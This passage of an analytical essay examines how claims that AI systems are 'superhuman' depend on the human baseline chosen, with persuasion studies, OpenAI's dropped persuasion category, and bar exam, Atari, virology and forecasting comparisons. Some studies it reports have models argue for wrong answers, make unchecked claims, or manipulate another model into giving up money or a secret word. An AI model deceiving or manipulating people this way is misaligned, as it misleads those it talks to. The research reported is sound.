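1 − 0.97^10 − 10 × 0.03 × 0.97^9 ≈ 0.035.

If every user had a true success rate of 3%, about 3.5% of those with ten comments would still show a rate of 20% or more by chance, and roughly three in 1,000 would show 30% or more. A researcher who plotted these rates would see a few users who seemed far more persuasive than the rest.

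An AI system with a true success rate of 15% would be five times as good as every user in this example. But if the researcher measured its rate accurately and ranked it against the users' observed rates, it would be only between the 96th and 97th percentiles. Luck can therefore lower the percentile of a system that is better than nearly all the users, and it makes the top-ranked user look better than they are.

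The Zurich researchers reduced this problem by requiring at least 30 comments. With exactly 30 comments and a true rate of 3%, only about one user in 4,000 would reach 18% by luck. About one in 170 actually scored above the personalised version, so most of these users must be more persuasive than average. But some may be less persuasive than their records imply. Someone with a true rate of 10% has a 7% chance of scoring 20% or more over 30 comments.

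Luck matters more for the community-aligned version. If everyone's true rate were 3%, about 6% of people with 30 comments would beat its 9% by chance, compared with the 11% the researchers found. Fewer people with longer records would do so, so 6% is a rough upper limit on what luck alone could produce.

The large share of users without any deltas also suggests that users really do differ in how persuasive they are. If every comment had a 3% chance of earning a delta, 74% of users with ten comments would have none, but only 40% of users with 30 comments would. Wiegmann and colleagues found that 80% of users with ten or more comments had none. Either the average success rate was lower in the years they studied, or many users had almost no chance of persuading anyone while a minority did much better.

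The AI system's success rate is also uncertain, because each version answered only about 160 of the remaining posts. At the lower end of its confidence interval, the personalised version's rate would be 13%, between the rates of the other two versions. That would place it somewhere between the 88th and 98th percentiles of all users.

### OpenAI's persuasion threshold

OpenAI tested persuasion because it was one of four categories of risk that the company had promised to track, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets four levels for each category. For persuasion, they depend on what kind of human persuasion a model can match:

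| Level | Persuasive effect of the model's content |
|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or to a conversation with a typical person |
| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Strong enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

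OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below after safety measures, and could continue developing it only if it was rated High or below. According to the o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025), the company used "indicator" tests to propose a level, which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed before deciding. The group rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion, the same level as o1.

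None of the four definitions contains a percentile, and OpenAI's descriptions of the forum test don't link the 95% mark to any level. The framework's persuasion entry uses "superhuman" only for the Critical level, which OpenAI called a "superhuman persuasive threat". A model at that level could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, so it would be far more persuasive than one that beats 95% of forum comments. Even the High level seems far beyond what the forum test can detect, because someone who changes opinion across a country is much rarer than one commenter in 20, or one in 100.

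OpenAI also changed its wording of the superhuman threshold over three months. In December 2024, the threshold for o1 was "> 95th percentile". In January 2025, for o3-mini, it was "»95th percentile", meaning much greater than the 95th. In February, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, which covers a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, returned to "> 95th" but dropped the word "superhuman". The models' results stayed at 80–90% throughout.

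OpenAI had begun to doubt the approach by then. It rated deep research Medium and wrote that the tool produced impressive structured arguments but was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion. It added that real-world risk also depends on how people personalise and distribute content and how often an audience sees it. Influence campaigns the company had detected often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a single forum reply cannot test.

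OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published two days later, omits the forum test. It still rates persuasion as Medium, but the only persuasion tests it lists are the two games in which a model manipulates GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 obtained a donation in 57% of conversations and got GPT-4o to say the secret word in 72%. These results allow comparisons between models, but without a human baseline they can't show whether a model is superhuman in any sense.

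### Why persuasion left the tracked categories

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. In the new version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk has to meet five criteria:

- there is a plausible path to severe harm;
- tests can measure the relevant capability;
- the harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
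- the harm wasn't possible with the tools of about 2021;
- the harm is immediate or can't be remedied.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't say which criteria they fail. The last is a likely candidate, since propaganda usually works slowly and others can answer it. The forum test also gives some reason to doubt that persuasion risks meet the second, because beating a random comment is a poor guide to whether a model could swing an election.

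OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed other ways of dealing with persuasion: rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its new label for risks it studies but doesn't yet track. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first version, and one that similar frameworks at other companies lacked. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

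The objection has some merit even if the forum test was weak. Restricting campaigning and investigating misuse may limit harm, but they don't show whether new models are becoming more persuasive. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a research category while it developed a better test, as it did with other risks it considered hard to measure.

The February 2025 card for deep research appears to be the last in which OpenAI reported a persuasion percentile. The day after the change, OpenAI (2025) published its card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the new framework. The framework's three tracked categories were now biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily, but that involves going along with people's opinions rather than changing them.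 In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again gave ratings for the same three categories. The 80–90% range therefore describes models from 2024 and early 2025, which are several generations old.

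## AI compared with skilled persuaders

Forum commenters are unpaid and argue in their spare time. Hackenburg and Ibrahim pointed out that other studies often took their human messages from non-experts on crowdsourcing platforms, and that these messages can be poor. Since 2025, several teams have compared AI systems with people who had more practice or more reason to try, including world-championship debaters and professional fundraisers.

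### Paid participants in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a financial reason to persuade. (The study is often cited as Schoenegger et al., after the first author of an earlier version.) They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. The other 354 each chatted with one quiz taker and tried to steer their answers. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and they rewarded persuaders whose partner chose the assigned answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, did the same job with another 354 quiz takers, and the remaining 180 took the quiz alone.

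Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders' advice 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points when it argued for the wrong answer but only 3.5 points when it argued for the right one. When human persuaders argued for the right answer, quiz takers already chose it 85% of the time, which left Claude little room to do better.

Claude's lead also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to about four by the tenth question. The human persuaders didn't lose influence. Quiz takers seem to have trusted Claude less once they caught it arguing for an answer they were sure was wrong. After that, they followed it 60.5% of the time, about as often as they followed the human persuaders, instead of 72.6%.

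In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3. Quiz takers followed it 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the earlier human persuaders on the same types of question, a gap that chance could explain. DeepSeek had a clear lead only when it argued for wrong answers. Whether an AI system beats paid participants therefore depends on the model, whether it has to mislead people, and how long they have dealt with it.

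The persuaders were still ordinary people, and the study can't show how much they differed in ability. Each was paired with only one quiz taker, so someone who persuaded their partner on all ten questions could have been exceptionally persuasive or just had an unusually trusting partner.

### Campaign advertisements and experienced debaters

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI systems with political advertising. In August 2025, they asked some of their 12,988 participants whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Before answering, one group watched an unrelated video, another watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the policy, and others chatted with one of four AI models. The advocate's video raised the share of supporters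 by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI models raised it by 20.3 points on average.

Chen and colleagues planned the same comparison for an advertisement against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. They instead used the result of an earlier experiment, in which an advertisement had shifted opinion by 9.7 points. Reweighting that result to match the new participants lowered it to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the AI models. The models lead either way, but the reweighting roughly doubles their lead. A second experiment in November 2025 ranked newer models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and Grok 4 last, but didn't test them against people.

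An advertisement lasts less than a minute and can't answer questions, whereas the typical chatbot in the first experiment wrote 614 words over seven turns. A campaign can learn from the results which product works better on voters who pay attention to it. But the results don't show that the models are more skilled than the people who make advertisements, because a chat with the advertisement's scriptwriter might also have been more persuasive than the advertisement.

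*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, against 20 experienced human debaters in formal debates, where both sides follow the same format. Five raters judged each of the 100 debates. Llama won 51.2% of them and had the sixth-highest average score of the 21 contestants, placing it at the 75th percentile of these debaters. The raters scored it higher than people for clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and originality. Each debater's score came from only about five debates, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but Llama clearly did not outperform the best individual.

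### Five groups of people against the same kind of AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison so far. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations, held between October 2025 and May 2026.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A web application randomly matched them with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or, as a control, an AI system that talked about a neutral, non-political topic. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person. The persuasive effect is the difference between the change in ratings after talking to a persuader and the change in the control condition.

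The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were instructed to persuade by providing information. They were more persuasive on average than every human group.

| Human group | Who they were and how they prepared | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 Prolific participants | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 Prolific participants who came through a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
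| Elite debaters | 56 world-championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after training with a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 staff of a British fundraising firm, who received the topics a week in advance | 5.9 |

The experts had a financial incentive to try hard. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, compared with about £12 for the people they were trying to persuade, and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners. Experts could also earn £1,000 bonuses. The coaching tool let debaters read the instructions given to the AI system that had beaten them and practise against it. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted their partner's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point.

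In the first two experiments, the AI systems had an average persuasive effect of 13.9 points. Subtracting their lead over each human group gives effects of about 6 points for random laypeople, 8 for tournament winners and between 9 and 10 for elite debaters. The AI systems were therefore further ahead of the elite debaters than the elite debaters were ahead of random laypeople.

The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet their effect was surprisingly small at 6.9 points, only about one point more than that of random laypeople. Canvassers usually work face to face, so much of what they have learned may help little in a chat window. They were the only professional persuaders among the five groups, but probably not the strongest opponents for this task.

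### Donations, and what remained months later

Participants can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the model to explain what individual donations achieve.

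The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI's lead was 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The June version of the study, summarised by Clark in *Import AI 462*, gave a lead of 10.8 pence for the same number of conversations, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis.

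Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the study overstates this result because donations of less than a pound may be weak evidence of how people really give. AppcoUK's figures support the objection. The firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Asking for that much is much harder than asking for part of a bonus someone has just received.

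The effects on opinion also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still detectable. In the donation study, the researchers found no lasting effect of either kind of persuader when participants received a new £1 bonus.

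### How much persuaders differ from one another

If persuasive ability is heavy-tailed, a few people might beat the AI even though their group's average is far below the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates was above the AI's average. The coached debaters appear twice, so these estimates describe 275 people.

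A persuader's average result is a noisy measure of ability. Suppose the outcome of a single conversation has a standard deviation of 20 points. The elite debaters had about 18 conversations each, so luck alone would give their averages a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used a model to estimate how much persuaders varied after allowing for luck. Across the pooled groups, the estimated standard deviation between persuaders was only 0.7 points.

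The researchers then fitted a normal curve to each group and concluded that a member's chance of beating the AI was below 0.1%. If coached debaters average 4.1 points below the AI, with a standard deviation of 0.7, a debater would have to be almost six standard deviations above the mean to match it. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in ten million is that good.

This is strong evidence about typical members of these groups but weak evidence about exceptional ones, because a sample of 275 is too small to show whether ability still follows a bell curve far from the average. Suppose one persuader in a thousand had an effect of 20 points, about twice the elite debaters' average and well above the AI's. A sample of 275 would include none of these people 76% of the time. They would also add little to the spread, raising the variance by about 0.1 from about 0.5 (a standard deviation of 0.7).

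The individual estimates don't add much to this. Models of this kind usually pull each person's estimate towards the group average, because an extreme result is probably due in part to luck, and they pull it a long way when the estimated spread is small. So the small spread may largely explain why no one's estimate was above the AI's. Without this correction, and with luck as large as in the example above, about one in six elite debaters would have beaten the AI's average by chance.

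The 0.7 for the elite debaters is also borrowed from the other groups. The model's estimate for them alone was zero, meaning their results varied no more than luck would predict, and the researchers used the pooled figure instead to be cautious. But with so few conversations, the model could easily miss real differences between debaters. Under the same assumption about luck, it would still give an estimate of zero about one time in five if the true standard deviation were 2 points. With that much variation, about 1% of elite debaters would beat the AI, even if their skill followed a bell curve.

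One can also estimate the AI's rank without the curve, using only the number of people it beat. If the AI really was better than all 56 elite debaters, the limit for clean sweeps puts it above about the 95th percentile of debaters like them. A clean sweep of the 19 canvassers would show only that it was above about the 85th percentile of similar canvassers.

The figure of 0.7 also measures differences within groups, which are much smaller than those between groups. Tournament winners were about 2.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople, or almost four of these standard deviations. If laypeople's abilities followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, only about one in 10,000 would be as good as the average tournament winner. Practice and prizes probably explain part of the gap, and laypeople's abilities may also vary more than the pooled figure of 0.7. The spread within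 the tested groups is therefore a poor guide to how well a different group would do.

Users of the debating forum seemed to differ much more, but the two results are compatible. Few comments are persuasive enough to earn a delta, so a modest difference in persuasiveness can multiply the success rate. The same reasoning could apply to the university fundraisers, the best of whom raised 20 times the median, because convincing one more donor may bring in a very large gift. People could be fairly similar in how far they shift a stranger's opinion in 14 minutes and still differ enormously in how many votes or how much money they win.

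### Whether speed counts as skill

The AI systems' messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI with human limits, delaying its replies by about 92 seconds and asking for short messages. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day until the average was close to the debaters'.

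With these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37 without the limits. Across 13 groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

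Limiting length and speed removed the AI's lead in the experiment, but it is less clear that the number of claims explains that lead, because the researchers didn't vary that number independently. In another study, Chen and colleagues found that conversations with more sources and numbers didn't change opinions more, and that telling models to rely on information made Claude more persuasive but GPT-5 less so. Liu and colleagues thought Claude's confident language gave it an advantage, but when Hackenburg and colleagues checked this, they found that their AI systems used fewer intensifying words than the people did.

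Whatever explains the tie, it raises the question of whether an AI system that wins by writing faster is a better persuader. Arguably it is, because speed is part of skill. Debaters have to think of their replies before the debate ends, and blitz chess players win by finding good moves quickly. A charity that wants donations doesn't care whether they came from insight or from fast writing. Clark calls the limits on the AI "artificial constraints", and Linch describes them as handicaps. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence even requires a system to work at least ten times faster than a large group of experts.

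The experiment measured typing as well as persuasion. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, while people usually speak at about 150. They also couldn't type while their partner was writing, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-generated text. The researchers acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers. The makers of AlphaStar limited how fast their program could act, partly to test its strategy instead of its speed, and the same reasoning applies here.

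Speed should count when the claim is about results in text chat, because anyone who uses an AI system there gets the speed too, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the system understands people better or chooses better arguments. The tie is the relevant result for that second claim, and it suggests that the AI was about as good as very well-prepared debaters. The limited AI would still have been well ahead of random laypeople, by about 4 points.

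In a spoken conversation, the AI would lose much of this advantage, because nobody can follow speech at 300 words a second. In text, a team of debaters could also reduce the advantage by dividing up the research and writing to send longer replies sooner. The experiments tested only individuals, so they don't show whether the AI is more persuasive than the best team.

### Politicians, salespeople and cult leaders

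The most obvious objection to calling these AI systems superhuman, meaning better than the best individual, is that the researchers didn't test the people most famous for persuading others. Linch distinguishes typical professionals, such as salespeople, from "peak human" persuaders, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. Some cult leaders have persuaded followers to give up their families and savings. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply to the people they tested and that "experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, may fare better".

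To match the AI, a person would need an effect about 4.6 points larger than that of the elite debaters, who were only 3.6 points ahead of random laypeople. Such people could exist, because debaters train to impress judges, which is not the same as changing a stranger's mind, and only the tournament selected people for success at persuasion itself.

Fame also may not predict who would do well in a 14-minute chat. A politician's votes and a cult leader's followers measure output rather than skill, so some famous persuaders might be ordinary in that setting, and some unknown salesperson might be extraordinary.

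A common reply is that the great persuaders are good at a different task. Clinton's listeners could see his face and knew who he was. A cult leader has months with each follower and can often cut them off from anyone who disagrees. In an anonymous text chat, both would lose most of these advantages and may well not beat a champion debater. The objection is therefore much weaker against the narrower claim that AI is better at persuading strangers through text.

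But the reply also narrows the claim. Much persuasion happens between people who know each other, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that relationships can make messages unusually effective. They are less sure that physical presence matters as much as people think. In large studies they cite, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations made no difference. A trusted friend or leader's advantage over a stranger may therefore come more from the relationship than from their face or voice, but these experiments didn't test relationships.

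Researchers also disagree about what counts as persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines it as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats deception as manipulation. By that definition, much of what cult leaders do isn't persuasion. Linch includes deception, building relationships and capturing attention, and places current AI systems between the typical person and the typical professional. Excluding deception wouldn't clearly favour the AI, though, because Claude's lead in the quiz was largest when it argued for wrong answers.

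Linch and Tadepalli both give real-world effects more weight than experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that persuasion is easier in experiments because participants have agreed to pay attention. In the November 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of them replied. Of those, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or between one in 600 and one in 300 of the voters contacted.

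These figures show that a persuasive system can have little influence if few people talk to it, but not that people would have done better. Voters also ignore texts from human volunteers, and the campaign would have had to randomly assign some voters to human texters to find out which they ignored more.

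## How the choice of people changes results in other fields

Researchers who compared AI systems with forum commenters, debaters and fundraisers reached different verdicts on persuasion partly because they chose different people. The same has happened in law, video games, virology and forecasting. An evaluator in any of these fields makes three choices that are easy to confuse:

- **Who takes part**, for example law students or experienced lawyers.
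- **Under what conditions**, including the time limit, the tools people may use and their pay.
- **Which summary stands for the people**: their average, the best individual, or the pooled answer of a group.

Even with the same people and conditions, the way human answers are summarized can change whether an AI system outperforms them. Suppose five people each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their average score is 80%, but a majority vote among them is right 94% of the time. An AI system that scores 90% therefore beats the average person but loses to the majority vote.

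### Bar exam takers and lawyers

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. US law graduates take the bar exam to qualify as lawyers. OpenAI didn't explain where this percentile came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart of results from the Illinois exam of February 2019.

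The month matters because states hold the exam in February and July, and many people who fail in July try again in February. NCBE (2026), the organisation that writes the exam, estimated that about 24% of the candidates in July 2026 were repeat takers. In February 2026 the share was 71%, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test-takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026). On the multiple-choice half of the exam, the average score was 140.7 in July and 131.2 in February. The same score therefore ranks higher in February. On the Illinois charts, a total of 290 is at the 59th percentile in July and the 85th in February.

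Martínez compared GPT-4's score with three other groups.

| Baseline population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 did better than 62% of all first-time takers, which includes everyone who failed and 31 of the 69 percentage points who passed. Its percentile among those who passed is therefore

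(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%.

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which matches its estimate for a score of 300.

Results that record attempts rather than people also count repeat takers more than once. Someone who fails twice and then passes appears three times, just as a prolific commenter appears many times in a random sample of comments.

The new percentiles are estimates too. NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the whole exam, so Martínez assumed that first-time takers' scores follow a bell curve and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. The essay score is even less certain, because the lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had no training as bar examiners and compared the essays with sample answers instead of using the official marking guide.

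How the researchers prompted GPT-4 mattered about as much as the choice of people. When the prompt only told it to answer each question, GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, which put it at the 48th percentile of people who passed. When the prompt included worked examples, it got 79.5% right and reached the 82nd percentile of the same group.

### Law after GPT-4

Newer models do much better on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly in Martínez's main tests. In March 2026, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered 88.5% to 93.5% of 200 practice questions correctly, according to Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026). Descrybe sells a competing product and reports a perfect score for it. The company acknowledges that any of the systems may have seen the questions during training.

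A month later, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reported the first documented case of a language model answering every question correctly on the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. A perfect score ties a model with the best human test-takers, but it can't show that the model is better than them because no higher score exists.

*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 117 essay questions from Taiwan's exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors. The best models reached the pass mark for lawyers, which 11% of candidates reach, but not the one for judges and prosecutors, which only 1–2% reach. But AI models marked the essays, and they may have marked them differently from Taiwan's examiners.

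Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, mixed the answers of eight AI models with those of 42 people preparing for the Thai bar exam. Human examiners marked the answers without knowing that any came from machines. The human candidates wrote by hand for up to three hours without aids, and each model answered each question once, without tools. The maximum score was 30 and the pass mark was 15.

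The verdict depends on the summary:

- On average, the models scored 13.1 and the people 12.0.
- Three of the eight models passed by their listed scores, compared with 15 of the 42 people, which is almost the same rate. (Akarajaradwong and colleagues count only two models as passing.)
- The best person scored 21, one point more than Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A lead of one point means little here, because the examiners often disagreed by more than that. They gave one answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10, depending on how severely each punished a missing citation.

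In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) also got different results when comparing AI with the average professor and with the best. Sixteen US law professors wrote questions like those students ask in contracts courses, answered them, and then judged 2,918 anonymous pairs of answers. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time, but the models did only about as well as the best of the 16. By the formula for clean sweeps, even a clear win over all 16 would show only that a model was above about the 83rd percentile of similar professors.

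*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares models with the best candidates' scores on four Indian law exams, averaged over several years. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat those scores on all four exams, which have objective questions, by 7.6 to 25.3 points. But on a written paper about legal practice and procedure, five graders gave Gemini 68.4 marks on average and the human answers 81.6.

In spring 2026, law professors in Maryland and their colleagues graded GPT-5.5's final exams on the same curve as their students'. Its grades ranged from A+ to B+, which *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) described as "far short of superhuman". The curve couldn't have shown a much better result, because a model that wrote far better answers than any student would also get an A+.

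By 2026, the best models scored far above typical bar candidates on multiple-choice questions and close to the best person in small groups on written answers. None of these studies compared the models with leading lawyers on real cases. The studies tested models from before summer 2026, so current ones may do better.

### A game tester and the record holders

For years, researchers measured progress in AI on a set of about 60 video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. They usually reported scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester:

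normalised score = 100% × (AI − random) / (tester − random).

On this scale, Rainbow, a leading program at the time, had a median score of about 200% across the games and a mean of about 800%, so it seemed at least twice as good as a person. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, objected that the tester was closer to a beginner than to the best players. They put the human world records for 58 of the games on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%.

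They then set 100% at the world record instead. Rainbow's median fell to 4.2% even though its play hadn't changed, and it beat the record in only two games.

The records also suggest that raw game scores are heavy-tailed, although there are only two human scores per game. The record in a typical game is 44 times the tester's score. If the tester were a median player and scores followed an exponential curve, only one person in 2^44, or about 18 trillion, would match the record. This isn't conclusive, because the tester may have been worse than the median player. If the median player scored twice as much as the tester, the record would be 22 times the median, which one person in about 4 million would reach on an exponential curve. A popular game could easily have that many players.

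The mean is stronger evidence. If the records average 993 times the tester's score, at least one of them must be that high or higher. Even if the tester scored only a tenth of the median player's score in that game, the record would be about 99 times the median. An exponential distribution would practically never produce such a score, so in at least some games the tail must be heavier than exponential.

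Game scores, like book sales, can be heavy-tailed even when skill is not. In some games the score grows for as long as play continues, and a good player almost never dies. Suppose each player has a fixed chance of losing in any minute. A player who makes fatal mistakes a hundredth as often as another lasts 100 times as long on average and scores about 100 times as many points, even though the two may play almost identically most of the time.

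People also took several hours to set the records, while researchers usually stopped AI programs after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues removed this limit and found that the limit explained little of the gap. In their tests, Rainbow's median score rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record, and it beat the record in three games instead of one.

By 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 had passed the human tester's score in all 57 games of the standard set. That made it superhuman by the field's usual measure, but a program can meet that measure in every game and still score a small fraction of the record in most of them.

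### Virologists, and novices with help

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, many with images. Virologists wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't easily answer them. The human baseline is unusually strong because each expert answered questions from their own specialty. Even with internet access, the experts averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions in their own fields.

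The test's makers recruited 36 virologists, so 94% means that o3 beat 34 of them. By the formula used earlier for small samples, we can be 95% confident that o3 was above about the 83rd percentile of similar virologists. Two of the 36 did better than o3, so it wasn't above the best individual.

The average of 22.1% doesn't mean that virologists get most things wrong at work, where they can ask colleagues, repeat an experiment and take a week over a problem. The comparison is with individuals, and a pooled answer from several specialists might have scored much higher than the average expert.

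The tools people use can affect the result as much as the choice of people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes novices who answered biology questions using language models. On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts scored 22.2%. The novices also beat the experts on a second test, 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower on a third, 25.3% to 32.5%.

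On most of the tests, the best model did better alone than the novices did with its help. In the test that the novices lost to the experts, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The score of a person with AI is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on what a model can score alone.

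Readers of AI companies' own reports can't always make such comparisons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines three model reports, all of which include some version of the virology test. Only the Gemini 2.5 Pro report gave labelled confidence intervals for that test, but it left out the human scores. By 2026, leading models were still far ahead of the average expert on the test, but that doesn't show whether they have passed the best virologists.

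### The public and superforecasters

In forecasting, the usual baselines are the general public and "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for roughly the most accurate 2% of participants in a large forecasting tournament. Superforecasters qualify through success at the task itself, unlike the virologists and bar candidates, who qualified through their training.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares both groups with AI models in an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Everyone gives probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. The institute grades forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

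When the institute launched the test in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best models, which did about as well as the public. By October 2025 the best model had passed the public but still trailed the superforecasters, scoring 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better). Calling that model superhuman at forecasting would have been right if the comparison was with the public, but wrong if it was with superforecasters.

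In October 2025, the institute projected that models would catch up with superforecasters around the end of 2026, so the result from that month is too old to show which is ahead now.

The human scores on ForecastBench are also pooled, with each group's entry being the median of its members' forecasts. Pooling usually helps because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose one person gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. If they had averaged their forecasts to 70%, the score would have improved to 0.09. An averaged forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree.

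An AI system with a score of 0.10 would therefore beat these two people's average score but lose to their joint forecast. A model that has passed the public's median forecast on ForecastBench probably beats most individual members of the public by a wider margin. A typical superforecaster working alone is probably also easier to beat than superforecasters as a group.

### Human scores in language tests

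Claims of superhuman natural language understanding (NLU) were common before chatbots became popular. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had obtained the human scores behind these claims in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* They noted that Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whereas language researchers often estimated a vague "human baseline" and treated it as an established level.

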